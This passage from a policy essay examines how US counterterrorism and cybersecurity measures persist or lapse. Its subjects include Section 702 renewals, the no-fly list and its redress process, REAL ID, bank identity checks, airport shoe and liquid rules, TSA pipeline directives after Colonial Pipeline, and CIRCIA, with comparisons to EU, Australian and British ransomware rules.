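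Most of the disagreement is about whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the collected messages for an American's communications. Opponents of a warrant say that agencies have already collected the messages lawfully, and that waiting for a judge could delay a warning to a target of hackers or terrorists. They also point to the sharp fall in searches since 2022. Supporters reply that the government would need a warrant to obtain the same American's emails directly, and that approval inside the FBI is no substitute for a judge's. Wyden, who has sought a warrant requirement for years, told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that he had never felt so close to real reform.

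On 12 November, 27 organisations asked congressional leaders to keep Section 702 out of the defence bill, according to Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026). They expected to have more leverage in the new Congress. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) points out that the kind of warrant rule they want would still allow warrantless searches of foreigners' messages. That article, from 4 December, still treated the renewal as undecided and mentioned no new vote, though its latest news on the defence bill was from 18 November.

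### Four reasons why renewal usually wins

Legislators' fear of blame is the most familiar reason. In November 2026 the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the director of the CIA warned Congress that delay would endanger the lives of Americans at home and troops abroad. Legislators can't easily disprove such a warning, and would remember it after an attack. Hollande's reversal after Nice shows how quickly an attack can lead to an extension, even when nobody has shown that the power would have helped.

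Secrecy makes the warnings harder to check. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that roughly 65 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing depended on Section 702. That shows that analysts use the material heavily, but not how much of it they could have obtained another way or how often it changed a decision. The effects of reforms are also hard to see. When Congress considered extending the 2024 law unchanged, the Brennan Center's Elizabeth Goitein told CyberScoop that "I don't think we know" what good it had done. In April 2026, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the government to publish the surveillance court's latest ruling within 15 days, but it was still secret when both chambers voted in June.

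Leaders can also attach a renewal to a bill that Congress has to pass. They extended the PATRIOT Act powers this way in 2009 and 2019, and Section 702 in December 2017 and December 2023. To vote against the surveillance, a member then has to vote against soldiers' pay or risk a government shutdown, and usually cannot offer an amendment. Most of these extensions lasted only a few months, and some led to a proper debate afterwards. A longer extension in the 2026 defence bill would undermine the purpose of a sunset clause more, because it would replace the debate.

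Clauses that let existing operations continue after a law expires protect investigations from a sudden halt, which is sensible when Congress misses a deadline by a day. They also let the executive keep using a power that legislators have declined to renew. When the Biden administration obtained a new certification shortly before the April 2024 deadline, the ACLU complained that surveillance could continue even if Congress refused to renew the law. But the same clause makes it safer for Congress to refuse, and the Brennan Center relied on it in June 2026 when it told members of Congress they need not fear the deadline.

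### What the lapses of 2020 and 2026 show

Fear of blame does not guarantee renewal, since Section 215 lapsed in 2020 and Section 702 lapsed in 2026. Opposing renewal also did legislators no obvious electoral harm. Nearly all House Democrats voted against the extension in June 2026, and their party won both chambers five months later, though surveillance may have had nothing to do with that result.

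These lapses give less reason to hope that sunset clauses produce careful review. The powers lapsed because the two chambers and the president could not agree on terms, and because Trump's threats and appointments drove away votes the renewals needed. Congress never concluded that either power was unnecessary. Both chambers had voted for renewal in 2020, and the House had passed a three-year bill only six weeks before the 2026 deadline.

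In one sense, that is how a sunset clause is supposed to work, because the government has to win a majority again each time. But the result depends heavily on luck, and a useful power could lapse just as a useless one could. Section 215 had also lost its most important use by 2020, and Section 702 still had nine months of court approval left when it lapsed. If Congress has not restored Section 702 by 17 March 2027, it will have to decide whether to let the collection itself stop.

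## How identity checks at airports and banks became routine

Congress put the post-9/11 controls that most Americans notice, those at airports and banks, in laws with no expiry date, so it never had to vote to renew them every few years as it did with Section 702. It left the details to officials, who can change the rules without another vote. A federal agency, state licensing offices and every bank in the country now run these controls as part of their daily work.

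| Measure | Information that goes in | Who decides | What happens to a person refused | How errors are corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airport screening | Name, birth date and sex from the airline; an identity document; scans of body and bags | An officer of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) | A further search, or no access to the gates | A supervisor at the airport, or a written complaint |
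| No-fly list | Names, birth dates, photographs and fingerprints, with the intelligence behind each listing | The Threat Screening Center, run by the FBI | No flights to, from, within or over the United States | A government redress programme, then the head of TSA, then the courts |
| REAL ID | Proof of identity, birth date, Social Security number, address and lawful presence | A state licensing office | No compliant licence; the person needs a passport or a paid check to fly | More documents, or an appeal under state rules |
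| Bank customer identification | Name, birth date, address and an identification number | The bank | No account, or a closed one | A request to the bank, which need not give a reason |

### The checkpoint and its agency

US airlines had used private contractors to search passengers for weapons since 1973 and had asked for photo identification since the mid-1990s. On the morning of 9/11, a computer system flagged more than half of the hijackers, but under the rules at the time this affected only their checked bags.

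In November 2001 Congress created the TSA and gave it a year to put federal screeners in every commercial airport. The agency hired more than 50,000 people. Passengers help fund it through a ticket charge, which has been $5.60 for a one-way trip since 2014, and Congress has used part of that money to reduce the deficit. Anyone who wanted to abolish the agency would have to find other screeners for more than 400 airports and replace the revenue from the charge.

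Congress votes on TSA's budget, but the searches continue even when a vote fails, because screeners count as essential staff and work without pay when funding lapses. AFAR's *TSA's 3-1-1 Rule* (2026) describes several recent shutdowns, the latest of which ended on 30 April 2026, that produced long queues and contributed to the loss of more than 1,000 officers. The checkpoints stayed open, whereas a power with a sunset clause would end, at least on paper, if Congress missed the vote to renew it.

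TSA screened over 858 million passengers in 2023, according to The Regulatory Review's *TSA Rules to Fly By*. Adults who have flown only since 2001 have never known an American airport without TSA screening. Robert Higgs and Charlotte Twight thought roughly this change in expectations mattered most. Jessica Katzenstein, an anthropologist who studies police, told States Newsroom that agencies adapt too, and that once officials have a tool they feel they need, it is "very, very difficult" to get them to give it up.

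### How names reach the no-fly list

On 9/11 the government's list of people airlines were barred from carrying had twelve names. A State Department watchlist had about 60,000, including two of the hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, whom officials had added in late August. The aviation authorities did not use that list, and both men bought tickets in their own names and boarded.

The government corrected this real fault by merging its lists. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025) describes how people are now added. The FBI or an intelligence agency nominates someone, and the Threat Screening Center accepts or rejects the name without a judge's approval. The basic test is reasonable suspicion that the person is engaged in terrorism, has been, or intends to be. To go on the no-fly list, the person must also pose a threat of attacking an aircraft, the United States or a US government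 facility abroad, or be capable of a violent terrorist act and pose a threat of carrying one out.

The no-fly list is a small part of a much larger watchlist. People on other parts of it may face extra searches or have an air marshal assigned to their flight. One part lists people who have some connection to a suspect but whom officials do not reasonably suspect of anything. A US citizen in that group can lose access to PreCheck, TSA's faster lane for travellers who pay a fee and pass a background check. Agencies also consult the watchlist when people apply for passports or security clearances or buy guns, and police officers see it during traffic stops. Like the surveillance databases, the watchlist has been put to new uses, though usually still for counterterrorism.

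The no-fly list's growth is hard to follow because the government seldom publishes numbers. Officials said the list had about 10,000 people in early 2011 and 21,000 a year later. Much of that rise followed the attempted bombing of a flight to Detroit on Christmas Day 2009 by a man who was in the government's source database but not on the list. By June 2016 the total was 81,000, fewer than 1,000 of them citizens or permanent residents. A 2019 copy that a hacker found on an airline's unprotected server had more than 1.5 million entries, many of them aliases and alternative spellings. The whole watchlist covers more than a million people, about 6,000 of them Americans, according to Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*.

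Austen Givens's point about blame fits this growth. Officials may face a congressional inquiry if they leave a future bomber off the list, as happened after the Detroit attempt, but they will probably never hear about it if they list a harmless person.

### Getting off the list

Some passengers are stopped because their names resemble those on a watch list. Airlines used to check the list themselves, often with little more than a name to compare, and in 2004 they repeatedly stopped Senator Edward Kennedy. TSA took over the matching in 2009 and 2010 and reduced these mistakes by requiring every passenger's birth date and sex.

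Some people have been put on the no-fly list by mistake. In 2004 an FBI agent misread a form and ticked the wrong boxes, which put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the list. Police arrested her at San Francisco airport in January 2005. The mistake became public only at the trial of her lawsuit, almost nine years later.

A traveller with a complaint applies to a redress programme that TSA runs for the Department of Homeland Security. GAO counted roughly 20,000 inquiries from citizens and permanent residents between December 2021 and September 2023, of which only 289 were related to the watchlist.

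| Outcome of the 289 inquiries | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 171 | 59% |
| Removed from the watchlist | 88 | 31% |
| Mistaken for someone on it | 21 | 7% |
| Moved to a less restrictive part | 9 | 3% |

Excluding the 21 people who were never on the watchlist, 97 of the remaining 268 (36 percent) came off it or moved down. This is not the error rate for the whole list, since people with a good case are presumably more likely to apply, and some may have belonged on the list when officials added them. But it is a high proportion for a list whose members mostly don't know they are on it. The government generally neither confirms nor denies a listing, because a real suspect who learned of it might change his behaviour or destroy evidence.

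Americans denied boarding because they are on the no-fly list have somewhat better rights. In 2014 a federal judge in Oregon ruled that the redress process gave them no meaningful way to answer the case against them. The government now tells them whether they are on the list and, when it thinks it can, why. They can send evidence and appeal to the head of TSA. In the period GAO studied, nine people asked for more information. One was downgraded from the no-fly list, and eight were still waiting when the period ended. One person appealed to the head of TSA and stayed on the list.

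Courts are the last resort for people on the No Fly List, and the government had found a way to keep many cases from reaching a decision. The Supreme Court's *FBI v. Fikre* (2024) concerned Yonas Fikre, an American citizen who had emigrated from Sudan. By his account, FBI agents told him during a business trip to Sudan that he could not fly home, and offered to help him get off the list if he informed on members of his mosque in Portland. He refused. He says the United Arab Emirates later held and interrogated him for 106 days at the FBI's request. He sued from Sweden. In May 2016 the government took him off the list and asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that there was nothing left to decide.

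Under an older rule, a defendant can end a case by stopping the disputed conduct only if it shows that the conduct cannot "reasonably be expected to recur". The government offered a sworn statement that it would not relist Fikre on the information it currently had. All nine justices found this inadequate because the statement did not rule out relisting him if he attended the same mosque or met the same people again. The government also pointed out that he had lived undisturbed since 2016. Justice Neil Gorsuch replied that the government could not rely on a guess about Fikre's future behaviour in place of an assurance about its own.

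The ruling let the lawsuit continue but did not decide whether the listing was lawful or what evidence Fikre could see. Justice Samuel Alito wrote separately that the government could still keep some of the list's workings secret, The Washington Times (2024) reported. In *Unanimous Supreme Court rules that no-fly case can go forward*, Papers, Please!, a group that campaigns against identity checks on travellers, accuses the government of delisting people who sue so that no court can examine its reasons. A procedure described by GAO offers a more innocent explanation. When someone who has sought redress sues, officials give the relevant agencies ten days to update the file, and a person who no longer qualifies is removed. Even under that procedure, people who sue get a quicker review than most listed people can expect.

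### REAL ID and the advantages of delay

All but one of the 9/11 hijackers had obtained some form of American ID, in some cases by fraud. The commission that investigated the attacks recommended federal standards for driving licences, and Congress passed the REAL ID Act in May 2005 as part of a spending bill for the Iraq war and tsunami relief. The act requires states to check applicants' documents, keep copies and give other states electronic access to their licence records. Applicants whose documents don't satisfy the state office can usually still get an ordinary licence, but federal officers don't have to accept it.

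The attacks gave less reason to pass this law than to merge the watchlists. The hijackers travelled under their own names, and most were in the country legally at the time, so many could have got cards that met the law's requirements.

States objected to the cost of the REAL ID Act and to what some considered a national identity card, and by 2009 about half of them had passed laws or resolutions against it. Successive administrations postponed the original 2008 deadline until 7 May 2025, so for years REAL ID looked like a failed control.

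The delay probably made REAL ID much easier to enforce. People renew their licences every few years, and most got a compliant one when they did. By December 2025, about 94 percent of travellers used a REAL ID or another acceptable document, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), so few people had reason to protest. If airports had begun turning passengers away in 2008, states with non-compliant licences would have been speaking for millions of angry residents.

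After May 2025, officers still let people without the right document through if they passed extra checks. Since 1 February 2026, such travellers have had to pay $45 for an identity check called ConfirmID. AirlineGeeks' *TSA Sets $45 Fee for Non-REAL ID Travelers* describes a search of passport records and questions about the traveller's history, which take 10 to 30 minutes. The payment covers ten days, after which travellers without the right document must pay again to fly. Paying doesn't guarantee that a traveller can fly, and WHYY's *U.S. air travelers without REAL IDs will be charged a $45 fee* notes that TSA may turn away anyone it can't identify. TSA's acting deputy head argued that the agency must know "everyone who flies is who they say they are" and that taxpayers should not pay for those who arrive without proof (TSA 2026).

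The rule has become stricter. In 2006 a federal appeals court upheld the identity check partly because a passenger could refuse it and accept a closer search instead. In 2008 TSA withdrew that choice for people who simply declined to identify themselves.

### Banks as the checkers

Title III of the PATRIOT Act, on money laundering, directed the Treasury to require *customer identification*, meaning that firms such as banks must verify who their customers are. Congress passed this requirement in 2001 with little public argument. In December 1998, regulators had proposed a broader rule that would have made banks build a profile of each customer's normal transactions and watch for departures from it. They received more than 200,000 comments, nearly all hostile, and withdrew the proposal within four months.

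Title III had no expiry date. It had a weaker safeguard, a clause that let Congress end the whole title by passing a resolution through a faster procedure. Congress repealed that clause in December 2004, shortly after it became usable.

Since October 2003 a bank has had to collect four pieces of information before opening an account, then check them against documents or other records within a reasonable time. It keeps the identifying information for five years after the account closes. The bank must also have a procedure for cases where it can't form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is. The procedure covers when to refuse or close the account and how to decide whether to report the person to the Treasury. The law forbids the bank to tell a customer about such a report. Banks and other firms filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 financial year,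 most of them for reasons unrelated to identity checks.

Because banks run these checks, the government avoids the cost of staffing them, and a refused customer must deal with a private company. Bank customers have no equivalent of the travel redress programme, but they can bring better documents, complain to a regulator or try another bank. Banks also have an incentive to refuse customers. In October 2024 TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion for failing to stop money laundering, while a bank that turns away an honest customer usually loses only that customer's business. Charities working in war zones, and companies that send migrants' money to countries such as Somalia, have lost accounts as banks avoided the risk. Identity checks are only part of the reason people and organisations lack accounts. In surveys by the federal deposit insurer, households without bank accounts most often say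 they do not have enough money to meet the minimum balance.

Customer identification was still required in December 2026, and a 2025 law had extended the requirement to companies that issue stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold the value of a dollar. Regulators also relaxed one detail that year by letting banks get a customer's tax number from a source other than the customer. No new attack was needed for either change. Banks have already bought the software and trained the staff to comply, so they have little reason to want competitors excused. Responsible Statecraft makes a similar argument about post-9/11 powers in general, that reversing them would mean unravelling two decades of ties between agencies, states and private companies.

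### Shoes and liquids

Two minor airport rules are convenient for testing the ratchet thesis because each followed a known plot and officials could drop either one without a vote.

On 22 December 2001 Richard Reid, a British follower of al-Qaeda, tried to light explosives in his shoes on a flight from Paris to Miami. Travel Weekly's *It's official* reports that airports began asking passengers to take off their shoes soon afterwards, and that this became a formal requirement in 2006. The requirement ended in July 2025. Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, credited better scanners and other layers of security, and Axios' *TSA's shoe removal rule gets the boot* (2025) reports that she also wanted faster queues before the football World Cup and the 2028 Olympics. Many other countries had already dropped the rule, and paying PreCheck members had kept their shoes on since 2013.

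The liquids rule dates from August 2006, when British police broke up a plot to destroy several transatlantic airliners with explosives disguised as soft drinks. Governments responded by banning almost all liquids from cabins. The ban lasted about six weeks and strained the airlines because passengers checked so many more bags (Fortune, 2025). TSA allowed bottles of up to 3.4 ounces (100 millilitres) in September 2006, after the FBI and other laboratories found that very small containers could not hold enough explosive to bring down an airliner.

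That limit still applied to most American passengers in late 2026. In September, TSA was considering letting some PreCheck members carry full water bottles at airports with newer scanners, but it did not have enough scanners or money to make the change nationwide, according to Katie Couric Media's *25 Years After 9/11, Airport Security Is Changing Once Again* (2026). Britain, where the plot took place, has moved faster. Baker reports in *The UK's airport liquid rules for 2026* that passengers at Heathrow, Edinburgh and Birmingham can take containers of up to two litres because those airports have installed scanners that produce three-dimensional images of bags.

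The limit on liquids and the shoe rule both lasted about two decades, partly for practical reasons. Officials relaxed the total ban on liquids within weeks because tests supported a milder rule and the ban was hurting airlines. The milder rule then stayed because replacing it meant buying machines for about 430 airports. The danger remains, so keeping the limit until better scanners arrive is defensible. The shoe rule is harder to defend on those grounds, because TSA had exempted millions of PreCheck members for twelve years.

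Identity checks have partly replaced the old searches. AARP (2025) reports that Noem cited REAL ID as one reason travellers could keep their shoes on. PreCheck's planned new lanes will have new scanners for bags and bodies, and will compare a traveller's face with a photograph so that members need not show a boarding pass (ABC11's *TSA considering allowing some travelers to bring water bottles through security* (2026)). The scanners are a sensible substitute for taking off shoes, but REAL ID is a poor one, because an officer cannot learn what is in a shoe by verifying a name. Reid, for example, was travelling on a British passport and was not on any no-fly list. French police had questioned him the day before and let him go.

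### The value of knowing who is on board

The best argument for identity checks is that a watchlist is useless if people can fly under any name. A list that airlines used and a routine check of documents would very likely have stopped the 9/11 hijackers al-Hazmi and al-Mihdhar. Terrorist groups can respond by sending people with no record, but this leaves them fewer recruits to choose from and rules out some of the most experienced. TSA can also search most passengers less closely if it has some idea who they are, which is how PreCheck works.

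Reinforced cockpit doors, which US airlines had to install by April 2003, protect against the 9/11 method without identity checks. A locked door keeps out a hijacker whether or not the authorities know of him, and it needs no database or appeals process. It can also keep out a pilot. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked out his captain and crashed the plane. The doors weaken the case for using identity checks against hijackers, though they don't protect against bombs. Defenders who credit the whole post-9/11 system with preventing another such hijacking can't easily say how much was due to the doors.

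Errors and inconvenience also fall unevenly. The Council on American-Islamic Relations, which has represented people suing over the watchlist, estimated in 2023 that more than 98 percent of the entries in the leaked copy were Muslim names. That means officials' mistakes affect Muslims almost exclusively. It doesn't prove bias, because a list compiled largely against al-Qaeda and Islamic State would contain mostly Muslim names even if officials made every decision fairly. Haris Tarin of the Muslim Public Affairs Council, who worked at the Department of Homeland Security for more than a decade, told States Newsroom that Muslims "were easy to go after because there was not much political consequence".

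That may also explain which controls officials relaxed. Taking off shoes annoyed nearly everyone who flew, so a cabinet secretary could win some popularity by ending the requirement. Very few voters will ever be on the no-fly list, and those who are may not know it. A politician who made it easier to get off the list would gain little and would risk being blamed for the next attack.

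## How temporary orders after ransomware attacks became standing duties

Governments responded to ransomware mainly by putting new duties on companies. Unlike people on the no-fly list, who seldom learn why officials listed them, a pipeline operator knows which rules it must follow and can pay lawyers to dispute them. Some of these duties began in one-year emergency orders that US officials kept renewing without a vote in Congress.

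### Four attacks and the official response

Many ransomware gangs now copy a victim's files before locking them and threaten to publish the copies, so even a company with good backups has a reason to pay.

In May 2017 WannaCry spread by itself through a flaw in Windows, using a leaked NSA tool. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts. A security researcher largely stopped it the day it began by registering a web address that the program checked before doing any damage. That November the White House published its rules on when agencies may keep software flaws secret, a small step towards restraining the NSA.

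The attackers behind NotPetya demanded $300 in bitcoin from each victim the following month. The code victims had to send with their payment was random, so the attackers could not have used it to unlock the files. Researchers concluded that the makers wanted to destroy data and had disguised the program as ransomware. It arrived in an update to Ukrainian accounting software and spread to companies around the world. The United States and Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and American prosecutors later charged six of its officers.

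Neither attack led Congress to require companies to report such incidents. That changed after May 2021, when a gang called DarkSide got into Colonial Pipeline's network through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. The ransomware hit office computers, but the company also shut down the pipeline as a precaution, and drivers in the Southeast queued for petrol. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, and the FBI recovered roughly half of it.

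In February 2024 another gang used a stolen password to break into the systems of Change Healthcare, which processes a large share of American medical claims. The login again required no second check. Hospitals and pharmacies struggled to get paid for weeks, and the gang took data on about 190 million people. The parent company, UnitedHealth, paid $22 million, but a second gang then threatened to publish the data. Federal officials advanced more than $3 billion in Medicare payments to keep hospitals and doctors solvent. In January 2025 they proposed requiring health organisations to encrypt patient data and add a second login check. They estimated the first-year cost at about $9 billion.

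The ransomware rules were much more closely tied to how the attacks succeeded than some of the 9/11 measures, which had little to do with the hijackers' success. Two large companies had not taken a basic precaution that official guidance had recommended for years, which is good evidence that voluntary guidance wasn't enough.

### The pipeline orders

TSA, the agency that runs airport checkpoints, is also responsible for pipeline security. Congress authorised it to regulate that security in 2007, but it relied on voluntary guidelines, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Department of Homeland Security Unveils New Cybersecurity Measures for Critical Pipelines* (2021). TSA issued its first binding order for pipelines under its existing authority on 27 May 2021, twenty days after the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline.

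Section 114(l)(2) of title 49 of the US Code lets the TSA issue an emergency order without the usual public notice and comment period if the agency's head determines that the order must take effect immediately to protect transport security. The order lasts at most 90 days unless the Transportation Security Oversight Board ratifies it, in which case it can run until its own expiry date. The board's members, who can send deputies, all work for the president. They are the secretaries of homeland security, transportation, defense and the treasury, the attorney general, the director of national intelligence, and a representative of the National Security Council.

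The 90-day limit has barely constrained TSA. DHS's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2025) lists ten pipeline orders between May 2021 and July 2024. The board ratified all ten, each within 37 days of TSA issuing it. The orders form two series, one mainly about reporting and the other about security measures.

| Year | Reporting order | Security order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | Report incidents within 12 hours, name a coordinator who is always on call, and look for weaknesses; expiry in May 2022 | Specific technical measures; expiry in July 2022 |
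| 2022 | Extension to May 2023, with 24 hours to report | Rewrite around results; extension to July 2023 |
| 2023 | Extension to May 2024 | Extension to July 2024 |
| 2024 | Extension to May 2025, with minor changes | Extension to July 2025, with clearer definitions |

In December 2021, TSA also amended both orders and issued similar ones to railways, which had suffered no shutdown comparable to Colonial's. A further version of the security order took effect on 3 May 2025 (Dragos, *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F*, 2025).

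The 2022 rewrite was the largest change. Pipeline companies had complained that the first security order treated the equipment that moves fuel like office computers. Restarting a device that controls a pump to install a fix may mean stopping the flow of fuel. TSA now sets the required results, such as separating office networks from pipeline controls, and each company proposes how to achieve them. Once TSA approves the company's plan, inspectors hold the company to it. Companies must also keep a plan for responding to an attack and assess their defences every year.

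The new approach was confusing at first. In a statement supporting its request to keep collecting these documents, TSA (2026) acknowledged that companies often had to revise and resubmit their early plans several times because they didn't understand what the agency wanted. By then every company covered had an approved plan. Keeping the paperwork current takes each of them about 800 hours a year:

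- 400 hours for the security plan
- 80 hours for the response plan
- 160 hours for the yearly assessment
- 160 hours for records that inspectors may ask to see

At $114 an hour, TSA's figure for a corporate security manager, that comes to about $91,000. This is a small sum for the roughly 100 operators involved, which carry 85 percent of the country's hazardous liquids and natural gas. But it leaves out the security measures themselves, which probably cost much more.

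A rule that lets companies choose their own methods could also be weaker. DHS says the new approach improves security, but outsiders can't check that claim because TSA treats the plans and compliance records as sensitive security information.

By 2024 renewal had become so routine that the board authorised TSA in advance to extend both orders past their 2025 expiry dates without another ratification. The text had to stay the same, TSA's head had to decide that conditions justified the extension, and TSA had to notify the board. In August 2025 TSA announced that it wanted to keep collecting the security paperwork, and nobody sent a comment.

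TSA proposed a permanent rule in November 2024. It would cover about 300 pipeline, rail, transit and bus operators, though bus companies would mainly have to report incidents. In January 2026 the agency was still relying on the emergency orders.

The threat hasn't gone away, and DHS cites intelligence assessments that China could disrupt American pipelines. That is a good reason to keep the requirements but a poor one to keep using an emergency procedure, because TSA had plenty of time to consult the public after 2021. A permanent rule would be harder to drop than a yearly order, but it would be better for the companies in one respect, because TSA would first have to publish its estimate of the costs and answer objections.

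### A reporting law without a rule

Congress created a much broader duty in March 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) replaces voluntary reports with compulsory ones to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the same department as TSA. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces the law to concerns after the Colonial attack and the SolarWinds breach, in which hackers reached government networks through a software update.

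The law left CISA to decide who must report. Its April 2024 draft rule covers organisations in 16 sectors, from energy to food, that are too big to count as small businesses. Some, including certain hospitals, communications providers and defence contractors, would have to report whatever their size. *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) gives an estimate of 316,000 organisations, including 72,000 defence contractors that already report to the Pentagon.

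A covered company would have 72 hours to report a serious incident, starting when it reasonably believes the incident has happened, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment after making it. For example, a water company that finds scrambled files at 9 a.m. on Monday and realises at once that it is under attack would have to report the attack by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If it paid the ransom at noon on Tuesday, it would have to report the payment by noon on Wednesday.

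CISA can use the reports to warn other likely targets and look for patterns. The reports are exempt from freedom of information requests, and regulators generally can't use them as evidence against the company. Frank Balonis of the security company Kiteworks told Poireault that this protection doesn't cover the incident itself. It also doesn't cover answers that CISA obtains by subpoena. CISA can subpoena a company that doesn't report, and the company can then be referred to the Justice Department. Under the draft, companies would also have to keep logs and other records of an incident for two years.

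More than four and a half years after Congress passed the law, no company has had to file a report under it. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and a later target of May 2026, then sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026. The rule was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Until it takes effect, most companies can choose whether to report incidents to CISA, but the main pipeline operators already must under TSA's orders.

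A shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security caused some of the delay. Companies also objected to the draft in large numbers, and many asked CISA to cover fewer organisations and to match the rule to existing ones. In 2023 a federal council had counted 45 reporting requirements run by 22 agencies. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) explains that an electricity or water company may therefore owe reports on the same incident to several agencies, each with its own deadline and definition of an incident.

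The complaint is reasonable, since filling in forms during an attack takes engineers away from repairs. Agencies can reduce the problem by sharing reports with each other. Under TSA's 2024 pipeline order, *SD Pipeline-2021-01D*, for example, CISA shares what it receives with TSA. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said in September 2026 that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the new rule to existing ones (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). Companies can't yet judge how well the rules fit together because the government hasn't published the final text.

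TSA issued a binding order within three weeks of the ransomware attack that prompted it, while CISA has spent years on a rule about much the same problem. Public consultation seems to explain much of the difference. It gave companies time to point out real faults, but it also left the government without the information Congress wanted in 2022.

### The information-sharing law and its two lapses

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that choose to share information about cyber threats, but does not require them to share it. A bank that spots a malicious web address can pass it to other banks and to the government without fear of an antitrust case or a lawsuit over the sharing. The bank has to remove personal information first. The act also lets companies monitor their own networks for threats.

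The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 provoked a debate about spying. Senator Ron Wyden called it "a surveillance bill by another name", because customers' data might reach the government along with the technical details. Congress had failed to pass similar bills in earlier years but passed this one after hackers stole the records of more than 21 million people from the federal personnel office. Critics replied that the office had neglected basic security, a problem that more information sharing would not have fixed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that recent inspector general reviews found no personal information that participants had shared in violation of the act.

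The act had a ten-year sunset clause and lapsed on 1 October 2025, during a government shutdown.

| Period | Status of the act |
| --- | --- |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | Extended in the bill that reopened the government |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | Extended in a spending bill, with effect back to the first lapse |
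| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | Extended in a stopgap spending bill |

Hardly anyone in Congress wants the protections to end. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has refused to allow a long extension unless Congress also bars federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. His complaint is mostly about the agency CISA, which has the same initials as the act. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of conflating the two. Thirty-five business groups asked on 1 November 2026 for a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill. Starks's *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (2026) reports that the House version of the bill includes one and the Senate version does not.

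The Congressional Research Service had warned that the sharing of threat information between companies might collapse without the act. Michael Daniel, who runs an alliance of companies that share such information, told Roll Call he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might be discouraging new participants. His members are the companies most committed to sharing, so he may be the last to notice a decline. The lapses were also short, and many companies probably expected Congress to restore the protections. Sharing can therefore survive a few weeks without the law, but the lapses are weak evidence of what would happen if it ended permanently.

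This is almost the reverse of the fight over Section 702. The affected businesses and the Trump administration both want the law renewed, but it still nearly expires every few months because it has become a useful bargaining chip.

### Europe, Australia and Britain

The European Union imposed cybersecurity duties through ordinary law from the start. Its 2016 directive on network security covered seven sectors. The replacement, NIS2, covers eighteen, including waste management and food. The Commission proposed NIS2 in December 2020, before the Colonial Pipeline attack, so no single shock explains the expansion.

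| Rule | Who it covers | Deadline | Ransom payments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU, NIS2 | Mostly medium and large organisations in 18 sectors | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72, final report within a month | No separate duty in the 2022 text |
| Australia, Cyber Security Act 2024 | Businesses with turnover above A$3 million, and operators of critical infrastructure | 72 hours after a payment | Legal in general, but the payer must report them |
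| Britain, 2025 plans | Public bodies, critical infrastructure and, for some duties, other organisations | First report in 72 hours | Ban for public bodies and critical infrastructure; others must notify officials before paying |

EU countries had until October 2024 to put NIS2 into national law, and the Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 for missing the deadline. NIS2 has no expiry date. The Commission must review how the law is working by October 2027 and every three years after that, but a review can't end the law as a sunset clause can. European companies, like American ones, complain about overlapping reports. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single website where a company could meet its reporting duties under several EU laws at once.

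Australia's duty to report ransom payments took effect in May 2025. The government wanted to know how much money gangs were collecting, because victims had seldom told anyone when they paid. A business that fails to report can be fined up to A$19,800, and the law limits how officials may use a report against the company that made it.

In July 2025 Britain's Home Office said it would ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms. Other victims would have to tell officials before paying, so officials could warn them if the money might go to a sanctioned gang. The ban needs legislation, but the cyber security bill that ministers introduced that November did not include it.

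Supporters of a ban on ransom payments argue that gangs will stop attacking hospitals that can't pay. Change Healthcare's experience suggests that paying achieves less than victims hope. But a gang may not know or care about British law, and a hospital with no working backups could lose systems that a payment might have restored. A ban could also push desperate victims to pay in secret, which would undo much of the benefit of compulsory reporting. It could do more harm to people outside the companies it regulates than any other measure that followed ransomware attacks.

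### Who carries the burden

The post-9/11 surveillance programmes collected information about people, mostly without their knowledge. A cyber incident report is largely about the company that files it, which makes it less intrusive than a phone record or a watchlist entry. Some personal data may still be involved. For example, the pipeline orders require continuous monitoring of important systems that employees use. But the main burden is money and staff time, and companies can pass some of it on to their customers.

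Operators have also had much more success changing the rules. Pipeline companies got the security order rewritten within a year, while people on the no-fly list had to sue for years to get a partial explanation. The companies could show officials which requirement would stop a pump, and the officials needed their cooperation. That influence probably improved the pipeline rules, but it can also weaken or delay a rule that would mostly benefit other people, such as patients whose hospital might have been warned earlier because of it.

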